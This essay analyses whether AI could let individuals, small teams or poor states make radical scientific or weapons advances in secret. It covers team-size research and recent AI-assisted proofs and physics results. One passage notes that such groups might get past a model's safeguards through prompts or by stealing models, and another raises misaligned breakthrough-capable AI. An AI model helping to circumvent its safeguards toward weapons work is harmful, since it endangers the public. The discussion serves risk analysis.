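# Whether AI could let small groups make radical scientific advances, and how far secrecy limits them

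## The claim and the steps it depends on

According to one account of catastrophic risk, artificial intelligence will let ten people with a rented laboratory invent a kind of weapon that used to take a national research programme, and finish it before anyone outside the group knows about the work. The same account applies to one person, an armed movement or the government of a poor country. The general term for all of these is "low-resource group", meaning one that lacks the staff, money and laboratories of a major research institution.

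Many AI researchers share some version of the worry. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in a 2023 survey 73% of those who answered the question felt "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The figure is hard to interpret because respondents could choose "extreme" if the outcome seemed likely or if it seemed terrible, and because the question covered groups that copy a known virus as well as groups that invent something new.

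### Where the claim comes from

The idea is older than modern AI. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, argued in the Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. He expected these technologies to require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His argument is about using such knowledge, so it works just as well if a large institution produced it.

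The best-known version of this worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom imagines what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In this scenario, Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret and failed. Few of his colleagues would have stopped publishing without an explanation, and explaining would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists abroad would also have made the same discovery independently.

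Bostrom generalises the story into the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventive policing or global governance. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In the easy-bomb case, the danger comes from the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual". He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

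The thought experiment gives only limited support to the claim about small groups. The discoverer is a professional physicist familiar with the best work of his day, and the nihilists and extortionists who later destroy cities only copy him. His discovery also doesn't stay secret. If a weapon is that easy to find, a small group that finds it will struggle to keep it to itself.

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) considers whether science could discover "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. Nielsen argues that such recipes could exist even though chance has not produced one, because matter can be arranged in too many ways for chance to have tried more than a tiny fraction in billions of years. Someone who understands how matter behaves can look for the dangerous arrangements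 directly. He imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown and seems impossible. Its inhabitants then learn enough chemistry to see that one well-made spark could start a fire that burns everything in its path.

If understanding directs the search, an AI system that supplies understanding might let a small group carry out the search. This inference from Nielsen's point establishes only a possibility. He does not show that any such recipe exists on Earth, and he offers a rough opposite to Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable.

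Mass destruction takes both the ability and the will, and few people have had both, because the ability took years of training and the cooperation of other trained people. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2023 that AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". AI Impacts' wiki page *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* quotes him and also sets out the argument that large projects have needed many workers, which handicaps any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, and that AI would let such a project go ahead with very few willing people. The page adds the objection that this argument identifies an effect without indicating its size.

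In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a 2024 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin describes automated research that lets terrorist groups or even individuals develop superweapons "quickly and secretly" as one example of misuse. In his scenario "21st Century Visigoths", a terrorist cell in a poorly equipped laboratory uses a stolen AI model to make a pathogen that kills more than half of humanity. Martin rates the scenario 5 out of 10 for plausibility and 8 out of 10 for severity, but says such scores come from initial intuition.

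His more detailed judgements are more cautious than the scenario. He finds a few routes to dangerous capabilities that could spread widely, but none that could both cause a global catastrophe and avoid bottlenecks in the supply of materials. In a variant of the scenario, novel biological weapons remain out of reach for small groups, which instead gain power from copied AI models and cheap mass-produced drones. He sees clear ways for AI to speed up prototyping, modelling and step-by-step improvement. He thinks it less clear that "tool AI", meaning systems that people direct and that have no aims of their own, would greatly speed up fundamental breakthroughs. His gut feeling is that systems able to do that might be ones whose misalignment is the bigger danger. He also thinks it is a large open question how much many kinds of research need physical feedback. But he accepts that faster weapons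 research could make it easier to do dangerous work in secret, with few people and short lead times.

### Copying, discovering and keeping secrets

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing replication with radical advance. Replication means repeating what others have done, with or without a published description. A radical advance is a new result that makes possible something nobody could do before, so small improvements to existing methods don't count. Evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. Martin cites a forecast from Anthropic that AI might speed up the development of biological weapons within two or three years, but he points out that it concerns the specialist knowledge needed to make existing weapons, not new ones.

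AI research shows the same gap. Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, observed that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, while smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. A small group in that position can be dangerous, but it depends on someone else having made the advance first.

Secrecy also comes in two forms. Output secrecy means withholding one's own results while still reading others' published work. Isolation means being cut off from other people's results as well. Szilard's walk is at most evidence that a radical advance is possible under output secrecy. He might have told nobody about the chain reaction, but he had the idea because he had just read about Rutherford. A group that publishes nothing gives up criticism and credit. If it is also isolated, it loses access to other people's ideas,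 which is a much greater loss. A project may also be compartmentalised, so that each member knows only what his or her own task requires.

Low-resource groups vary so much that a single verdict on all of them would mean little. The working scale below is this report's own, and its budgets are round-number guesses for a single project.

| Actor | Budget | What else it has |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Up to about $100,000 | One person's skills, rented computing, no colleague who might talk |
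| Team of about ten | Up to a few million dollars | Several specialisms and small premises |
| Well-funded non-state organisation | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Paid staff and several sites, usually under some outside scrutiny |
| Poor state | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Universities, territory and legal authority, with foreign intelligence services watching |

Larger groups tend to have more resources but find it harder to keep secrets. A poor state, for example, can build a laboratory that no individual could afford, but it has to stop far more people from talking.

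### The five steps

For the claim to hold in full, five things have to be true of the same group and the same project:

1. The group can get a sufficiently capable AI system.
2. The system supplies the expertise and labour that the group lacks.
3. The physical work that remains is within the group's means.
4. The work succeeds without outside contact.
5. The result gives the group serious power.

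80,000 Hours thinks terrorists or rogue states are less likely to have AI that could create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China seem most likely to control it. It says terrorists or rogue states could still get access by using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, stealing a model, or using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Bergal doubted that the leading organisations could keep software secret from a determined and well-funded thief. A group with a copy of a model may still need a great deal of inference compute, the computing work spent on running a trained model, to carry out a research project.

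The argument that AI could supply expertise and labour depends on agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own using tools such as code, search or laboratory software. The relevant measure is uplift, the improvement in what a group can achieve with AI compared with what the same people could achieve with other available tools. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives an example from code-breaking. Half a dozen mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, might at best produce one promising new idea a year, for roughly a million dollars. By the paper's estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Each attempt would then cost less than a dollar, so it would be worth the money even with only a millionth of the human team's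 chance of success.

These figures are illustrative, and they depend on a condition that Generous and colleagues state, which is that somebody must be able to check easily whether an answer is right. Formal verification meets this condition in parts of mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in a strict logical language without a human referee following each step. Checking a new material or organism may require an experiment that takes months, in which case a thousand candidates would require a thousand experiments. Attempts that are easy to make are also worthless if none of them has a real chance of success.

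How much physical work remains depends heavily on the field, and a proof or a piece of software needs almost none. Martin therefore rates cyberattacks as much easier to automate than nuclear weapons research, which may need real-world data that are hard to get. The online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* says that nuclear and biological weapons have been confined to a few states partly because of "technical, financial, and logistical barriers", and only some of these are gaps in knowledge. The physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but fissile material was scarce, and in 2019 Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states and no non-state group thought to have ever had a nuclear weapon. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from one another rather than from written instructions.

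Besides publishing, researchers use outside contact to learn from colleagues that an approach has already failed, to hire people with skills they lack, and to have strangers find their mistakes. A group that keeps its output secret can still read others' work, but it loses most of the correction from outsiders. AI might replace some of these contacts, and if it reduces the number of people a project needs, fewer people could leak its secrets.

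Finally, power can mean a lasting advantage, such as a weapon that rivals lack, or just the ability to do great harm. A group can lose a lasting advantage through independent rediscovery, where others find the same result without knowing of the first discovery. A group that only wants to do harm needs to keep its secret only until it acts. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation, but that this might reflect only the current state of the technology. They also warned against taking comfort from the absence of published breakthroughs, because a country that had made one would try to hide it.

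### Why the steps do not multiply

The claim requires all five steps to hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 30% chance. If the steps were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and the claim would look very unlikely.

One very capable AI system could make several of the steps easier at once, so the steps are not independent. It could do the work of missing specialists, plan experiments so that fewer are needed, coach a beginner in the lab, and catch errors that an outside critic would otherwise catch. To show the effect, the invented 30% chance for each step can be split into two cases. In this example, a group has a 0.2 probability of getting such a system, and each step then holds with probability 0.8. Without the system, each step holds with probability 0.175. Any single step still has a 30% chance overall, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.175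 = 0.3. If the steps are independent within each case, the chance that all five hold is 0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.175⁵, or about 6.6%. That is 27 times the chance if the steps were fully independent.

The sound approach is to ask how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have held. Martin does this in his model of AI-driven war, where the outbreak of war is conditional on somebody having built the weapon, and escalation is conditional on war.

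A small group's dependence on AI can also count against the claim. Owners may guard the most capable systems most closely, so the group would seldom have access to one that is capable enough. And if a capable system is easy to get, the group's rivals and intended victims can get it too. AI Impacts lists among the counterarguments that AI that contributes general cognitive labour should also speed up work on reducing the dangers. Wide access would therefore make any one group more likely to make a discovery, but it would also make others more likely to rediscover it and defend against it.

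## Why breakthroughs came to need large institutions

To replace a research institution, AI has to supply what the institution supplied, much of which never appears in a paper's list of authors. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. The engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, and Intel, their employer, hired him. Without an employer, Hoff and Mazor would have had a design they could not build.

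Research also takes a lot of routine work, such as repeating a measurement hundreds of times or cleaning the data. An institution can buy an instrument too expensive for any single project and share it among many. It pays salaries through years when nothing succeeds, and it keeps samples and records that took decades to collect. Its researchers have colleagues nearby who may spot a mistake before anyone spends another year building on it.

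The benefits of training take even longer to appear. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes training as an investment that compounds, since someone trained in their twenties may still be producing results and teaching others thirty years later. Supervisors also pass on tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which results to trust. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, adds that papers usually omit the failed attempts and practical tricks behind a result, so newcomers have to work out again what others in the field already know. In a large laboratory, they can often ask a colleague.

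### The growth of teams

Research has moved from individuals to teams in almost every field. In the Web of Science, a large database of research articles, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 between 1955 and 2000. Teams grew in 170 of the 171 subfields of science and engineering.

Expensive equipment explains only some of this growth. Social scientists rarely need costly instruments, yet the share of their papers written by teams rose from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000. In mathematics, the share rose from 19% to 57%.

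Papers by teams also attract more attention. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Self-citation accounts for only a small part of the gap. In the 1950s, the most heavily cited papers were still more likely to come from one person. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to reach 1,000 citations.

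These figures show who produces influential work, not how many people a discovery needs. A team may receive more citations because its members have more friends and attend more conferences. Able researchers may also find it easier to attract collaborators.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones argues that as a field accumulates knowledge, each newcomer has more to learn before reaching the frontier, because people are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate. He calls this the burden of knowledge, and it would apply to mathematicians as well as to chip designers. Newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or master a narrower area, which makes them more dependent on other people.

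To test the idea, Jones used about 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and found birth dates for roughly 55,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes with public records. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors' age at their first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Specialisation, measured by how rarely solo inventors switched technical fields between consecutive patents, increased by about 6% per decade.

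Team sizes differed between fields, with an average of 2.91 inventors on drug patents and 1.41 on patents for amusement devices. Jones measured how much knowledge an invention rested on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back. Inventions with more patents behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors. But the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field, regardless of how much knowledge its inventions rested on. In his model, people avoid careers that demand far more study for the same income, so those who enter a field with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead of studying for longer.

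This narrowness is a serious problem for a group with few resources. Ten people who each know a tenth of what a project requires can complete it only if each knows a different tenth, and a group that can't advertise for members is unlikely to find them. AI seems most likely to help with this problem. Qi argues that language models make it possible to copy know-how that people used to learn only through apprenticeship and long collaboration. If he is right, one system could supply much of the knowledge that a group's specialists lack.

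Most patents describe small improvements, so Jones's data are better evidence about ordinary invention than about radical advances, and the inventors whose ages he could find are not a random sample. There are also other explanations for falling research output per person. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares research to a car that needs more fuel to go the same distance. The road may have become steeper, or the engine may have become worse, meaning that scientific institutions waste much of the extra money and staff they receive. The second explanation would be better news for small groups, because discoveries would then need less than institutions spend on them.

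### More researchers for the same progress

Economists who study growth usually describe the production of knowledge with an equation of this form:

ΔA = c × Lᵐ × Aⁿ

Here A is the existing stock of ideas, which in practice has to be a measurable stand-in such as the density of components on a chip. ΔA is the amount added in a year, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant for how fruitful the field is. The exponent m describes what extra researchers add. It is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent n describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the main effect is that earlier researchers have already taken the easy discoveries. (Textbooks usually write λ for m and φ for n.)

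Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × Lᵐ × Aⁿ⁻¹. If n is below 1, the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

The density of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that sustaining this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Four decades at that pace contain about 20 doublings, so if the number of researchers rose by the same proportion each time, each doubling needed about 16% more researchers than the one before (1.155^20 ≈ 18). With m set to 1, this implies that n is about 0.79, which means that old ideas helped greatly in finding new ones, but not quite enough to keep progress steady with a constant workforce.

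Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund extended the finding beyond the United States.

Whether this means that ideas are "harder to find" depends on how research productivity is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier draft, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. In the chip example, density is about a million times higher after 20 doublings, so the next doubling adds about a million times as many components to a chip as the first one did. Measured by components added per researcher, productivity is roughly 58,000 times what it was in the early 1970s, even with 18 times the staff. But a group that wants to produce the next doubling still needs 18 times as many people as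 it would have needed then.

The equation is less informative about a group that wants a single result, because it describes the combined output of a whole field. Most of that output consists of small steps, and one person can still have an important idea. A small group that reads the published literature has nearly the same A as everyone else and is short only of L. AI agents could add to L, but output might not rise in proportion to their number. A thousand copies of one model may try the same approaches, in which case m would be well below 1.

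### Do small teams make the more original discoveries?

One well-known study seems to favour small groups. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; later version in *Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 50 million articles, patents and software projects to see whether each displaced earlier work or built on it. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it but not the older work it drew on, and as developing existing ideas if they cite both.

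The disruption index puts a number on this:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite the references but not the paper. The index, D, runs from −1 for pure development to +1 for pure disruption. If six later papers cite only the paper, four cite both it and its references, and ten cite only the references, D is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 10), or 0.1.

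Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one person to fifty, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. This is partly because small and large teams do different kinds of research. But when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and controlled for subject, nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

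Disruption in this sense differs from radical advance. Wu and colleagues contrast a theoretical paper on self-organised criticality, which launched new lines of research, with a paper for which Wolfgang Ketterle won a Nobel Prize. Ketterle's team had made a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted decades earlier. The first paper scores as disruptive and the second as development, because later authors almost always cite the second together with the work that led up to it. But making a state of matter that had existed only in theory is close to what "radical advance" means here. Building the first example of a weapon that physicists already knew to be possible would probably score low too.

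The index also has a technical flaw. The more references a paper lists, the more likely it is that a later paper that cites it will also cite one of them, and so count in B instead of F. A longer list also increases R, which pushes the score towards zero. In the example above, suppose the paper had listed more of the related work. Of the ten papers that cite it, three might then count in F and seven in B, with 90 others citing only its references. The score would be (3 − 7) / 100, or −0.04, although the paper's influence was the same.

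Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this flaw produced most of the apparent advantage of small teams, because larger teams cite more references. Using a database of about 60 million publications, they first reproduced the small-team advantage. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of single authors. After this change, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty.

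They also devised a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers, it separated breakthroughs from ordinary work better than the old index. By the new index, disruption rose with team size in all four scientific domains they examined and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

Huang and Xie's correction is not conclusive. Deleting references changes other parts of the calculation, and they do not treat the exercise as an estimate of cause and effect. Their conclusion covers only scientific papers, so the results for patents and software need separate checks. Other researchers have also had little time to test the paper, which dates from October 2026. But several earlier studies had documented the problem with reference lists, and that is enough to make the original finding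 weak support for the idea that small groups have an advantage in radical science.

### Small teams in rich institutions

Huang and Xie also report that Nobel Prize papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same fields and decades. They use this as evidence for large teams. But a team of six or seven is strikingly small when the question is what low-resource groups can do, since it could fit in a rented laboratory.

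The support those people had matters more than their number. In *Multi-university research teams* (2008), Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi studied 4.2 million papers published over three decades. They found that collaborations between universities were the fastest-growing kind of authorship and produced the highest-impact papers when they included a top-tier university. The author list of a two-person paper leaves out most of the support such a university may provide, including technicians, a library, a workshop, seminars, a hospital and years of training.

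Astronomy is an obvious case. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) accepts the argument for small teams and concludes that they need access to observing time. Three astronomers can make a discovery in a few nights, but only with a telescope that a much larger organisation has built and maintained.

One finding by Wu and colleagues seems to point the other way. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that the cause may be cautious reviewers or the need to stick to an approved plan, and they praise solo researchers who are "bold" and "broke". But a researcher without a grant usually still has a salary, a journal subscription and colleagues. The finding suggests that small teams can do original work without special funding, but it doesn't show that they can do it without an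 institution.

### What limits different fields

How much an institution matters depends on what is holding a field back. The grouping below is rough, and many fields belong partly in more than one row.

| Main limit | Examples | Position of a low-resource group |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Pure mathematics, theoretical physics, most software | Needs people, ordinary computers and the published literature |
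| Data | Human genetics, epidemiology, parts of astronomy | Can use public data, but struggles to collect its own |
| Apparatus and materials | Particle physics, chip manufacture, drug testing, nuclear weapons | Needs sites, equipment or supplies that few organisations have |

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, draws the most important distinction, between mathematics, where a proof settles a question, and the empirical sciences, where only an experiment can. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and AI systems have already solved open mathematical problems with few people involved. In fields like mathematics, the main obstacle is the burden of knowledge. If AI removes it, a small group may have most of what it needs.

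Software belongs in the first row only if ordinary computers can run it. Training the largest AI models takes data centres, so that part of computer science depends on apparatus as much as particle physics does.

In fields that rely on data, what a small group can do depends on what others publish. Anyone can study a public archive of telescope images, but following the health of half a million people for twenty years takes clinics, staff and the participants' trust. Better analysis can't replace records that nobody has collected. A poor state is better placed than a private group to collect them, because it may run hospitals and a census.

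A project can also belong to different rows at different stages. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction belongs in the first row, but building the bomb belongs in the third. Evidence that a small group could have had the idea is therefore only weak evidence that it could have finished the project.

These limits can change, often because institutions have already paid to remove them. For decades, finding a protein's shape required a difficult experiment. The results built up in public repositories, which King credits with helping to make the AI system AlphaFold possible. A free database now offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, so a group of three can look up in seconds what might once have taken a laboratory months to determine. The group still needs a laboratory to find out what a newly designed protein does in a living cell.

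## What AI has discovered with few people involved

Mathematics should be the easiest field for a small group with AI, and the most striking recent result is mathematical. In November 2026, one mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Recent results in physics, biology and astronomy also involved very few people. But most of these people had substantial resources, because they worked for the companies that make the leading AI systems or had those companies' support.

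### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann used the zeta function to estimate how many prime numbers lie below a given value. His hypothesis is that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If this is true, the primes lie about as evenly along the number line as they could.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal verification. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers.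 Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Anthropic's AI model Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied.

Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone must also check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed this by comparing the statement with the version in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. One day after the release, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" in the proof. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that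 the volunteers ran several proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid argument. Another team cut the code to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). A physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw drew a lot of attention online, but experts still think the proof is sound (Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*).

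Alpöge and Claude had checked the argument in Lean before he announced it, so he could have good reason to believe a proof he did not fully understand without showing it to a referee. In most fields, a small group cannot verify its results this way.

Whether the proof is a radical advance depends on what it lets people do. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and had proved large parts of number theory and some results in computing on the condition that a more general version holds. Alpöge claims to have proved that version too, although the two organisations' certificate covers only the original. If he is right, all those conditional results become theorems, which nobody could achieve before, and the proof would be a radical advance within mathematics. It changes much less outside mathematics, because anyone designing an algorithm could already act as if the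 hypothesis were true.

Alpöge was well resourced. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he graduated top of his class at Harvard, announced on leaving that he wanted to solve this problem, and earned a doctorate from Princeton. He also used an internal version of Claude, so nobody outside Anthropic could have done the same work with the same tool.

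It is also hard to know how long mathematicians would have needed without AI. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had not used AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the manuscript is 940 pages long and that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. If he can complete it, he will have found his own route to the result at almost the same time.

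Something similar happened in September with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced a solution to one version within hours of Tristan Buckmaster posting about his progress with Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster had been in contact with OpenAI, so the discoveries were not fully independent. But the episode suggests that AI may often speed up discoveries that several people are already close to making.

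### Erdős's problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which have become a popular test for AI. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their AI systems had solved nine of them, including two that had been unsolved for 56 years. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the researchers combined language models with Lean so the systems could both produce and check arguments. Although the problems were public, the systems came from one of the world's richest AI laboratories.

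Probably few of the nine are radical advances. Erdős's problems vary greatly in difficulty and importance, and some stayed unsolved because few people tried them. A count of successes leaves out the failures, so it may reflect which problems suit AI more than how much AI can do. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that this doubt was reasonable for earlier results, but he thinks the Riemann proof is different because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign.

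Another of Erdős's questions is arguably more important. About 80 years ago, he conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a family of counterexamples. Jeannot says the model used sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

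### How much expertise the people supplied

Low-resource groups can't use a laboratory's internal models unless they steal them, so results from public models are more relevant to them. In February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem he had worked on for several weeks. According to Jeannot, the model needed a few hours and about thirty attempts. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry. His claim had not been peer reviewed when The Decoder covered it in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

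Knuth and Schmitt are both professionals who knew which questions were open, could state them precisely, and could judge the answers. A well-documented case of an amateur solving an important open problem with a chatbot would be much better evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise.

A calculation in particle physics comes closer to this, at least in how little the people using the AI had to contribute. Matt von Hippel used to work on scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. He had challenged AI companies to solve one of the field's big outstanding problems. Staff at Anthropic asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve. They then gave it a one-sentence description of a "nine-loop" calculation, a level of precision nobody had reached, and kept telling it to continue.

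Claude's work cost between $1,000 and $2,000, according to *Some HEP-TH News*, a blog post by Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University. Woit wonders whether any "button-presser with a couple thousand dollars and no expertise" could now replace theorists who do such calculations.

An individual could easily afford this. But Claude appears to have used known methods, so this was a very hard calculation, not a radical advance. The answer also went to the physicist Lance Dixon, who had techniques for validating it. A non-expert who didn't know Dixon would have had no good way to tell whether the long formula was right.

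AI can also help trained researchers work outside their own field. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist on a one-year visit to OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra, the company's latest model at the time, on a problem in lattice gauge theory, which replaces continuous space with a grid so that physicists' equations have an exact meaning. The method works well for some forces but has difficulty with the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Martin Lüscher solved a simpler case in 1998. Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result, and after several rounds with the model and outside experts, he had a proof that he describes as led by Astra.

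In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit notes that Craig is not a mathematical physicist and had apparently never written about lattice gauge theory. Craig seems to have found a way around the burden of knowledge, although he had a career's training in a neighbouring field, a post at OpenAI and experts to consult. The result needs more checking, because his 123-page preprint is recent and Woit had not followed its details.

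### Quantum gravity and the problem of checking

Physicists have no agreed theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's account of gravity as the curvature of spacetime. The usual methods give infinite answers when applied to gravity. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a way around this in a preprint posted on 25 November 2026 as sole author. He reported working on it for months with GPT-6 Astra and using about 400 million tokens, the text fragments in which AI companies measure usage.

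The paper lists his affiliation as Stanford University. He also works at OpenAI, which supplied the computing, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). In October he had said that in such work he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while AI agents develop calculations, try other approaches and review arguments.

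In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) starts with a region of spacetime between an earlier and a later event. Its boundary consists of the paths of light spreading out from the first event and of light converging on the second. Before introducing quantum mechanics, he solves Einstein's constraint equations on this boundary, leaving only the variables that can change independently. He then turns those variables into quantum operators and joins neighbouring regions by summing over all possible states of their shared boundary.

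As a test, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. His method gives a finite answer where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. He also derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, including a known correction, and recovers Einstein's equations as an approximation at low energies.

If all of this were correct, it would be a radical advance in theory, but the approach has close predecessors. Wieland (2024), in *Quantum geometry of the null cone*, had already presented a quantum treatment of gravitational data on such surfaces. Four months before Chandrasekaran's preprint, Ciambelli and Klinger (2026), in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, quantised two intersecting surfaces separately and then joined them. Chandrasekaran and his model were adding to a public literature, and he acknowledges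 that parts of his method follow the spirit of earlier proposals.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the paper doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that he also had Claude review the paper, and that Claude identified more than ten problems. Oppenheim is well qualified to judge the paper but not neutral, because he supports a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out.

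Woit dismissed the preprint as a "publicity stunt" by OpenAI. He said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity, and none had held up. This is a good reason to doubt the preprint at first, but it isn't evidence of a specific mistake. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more positive about the amount of work, which he thought would have taken years before AI and now takes perhaps a few months.

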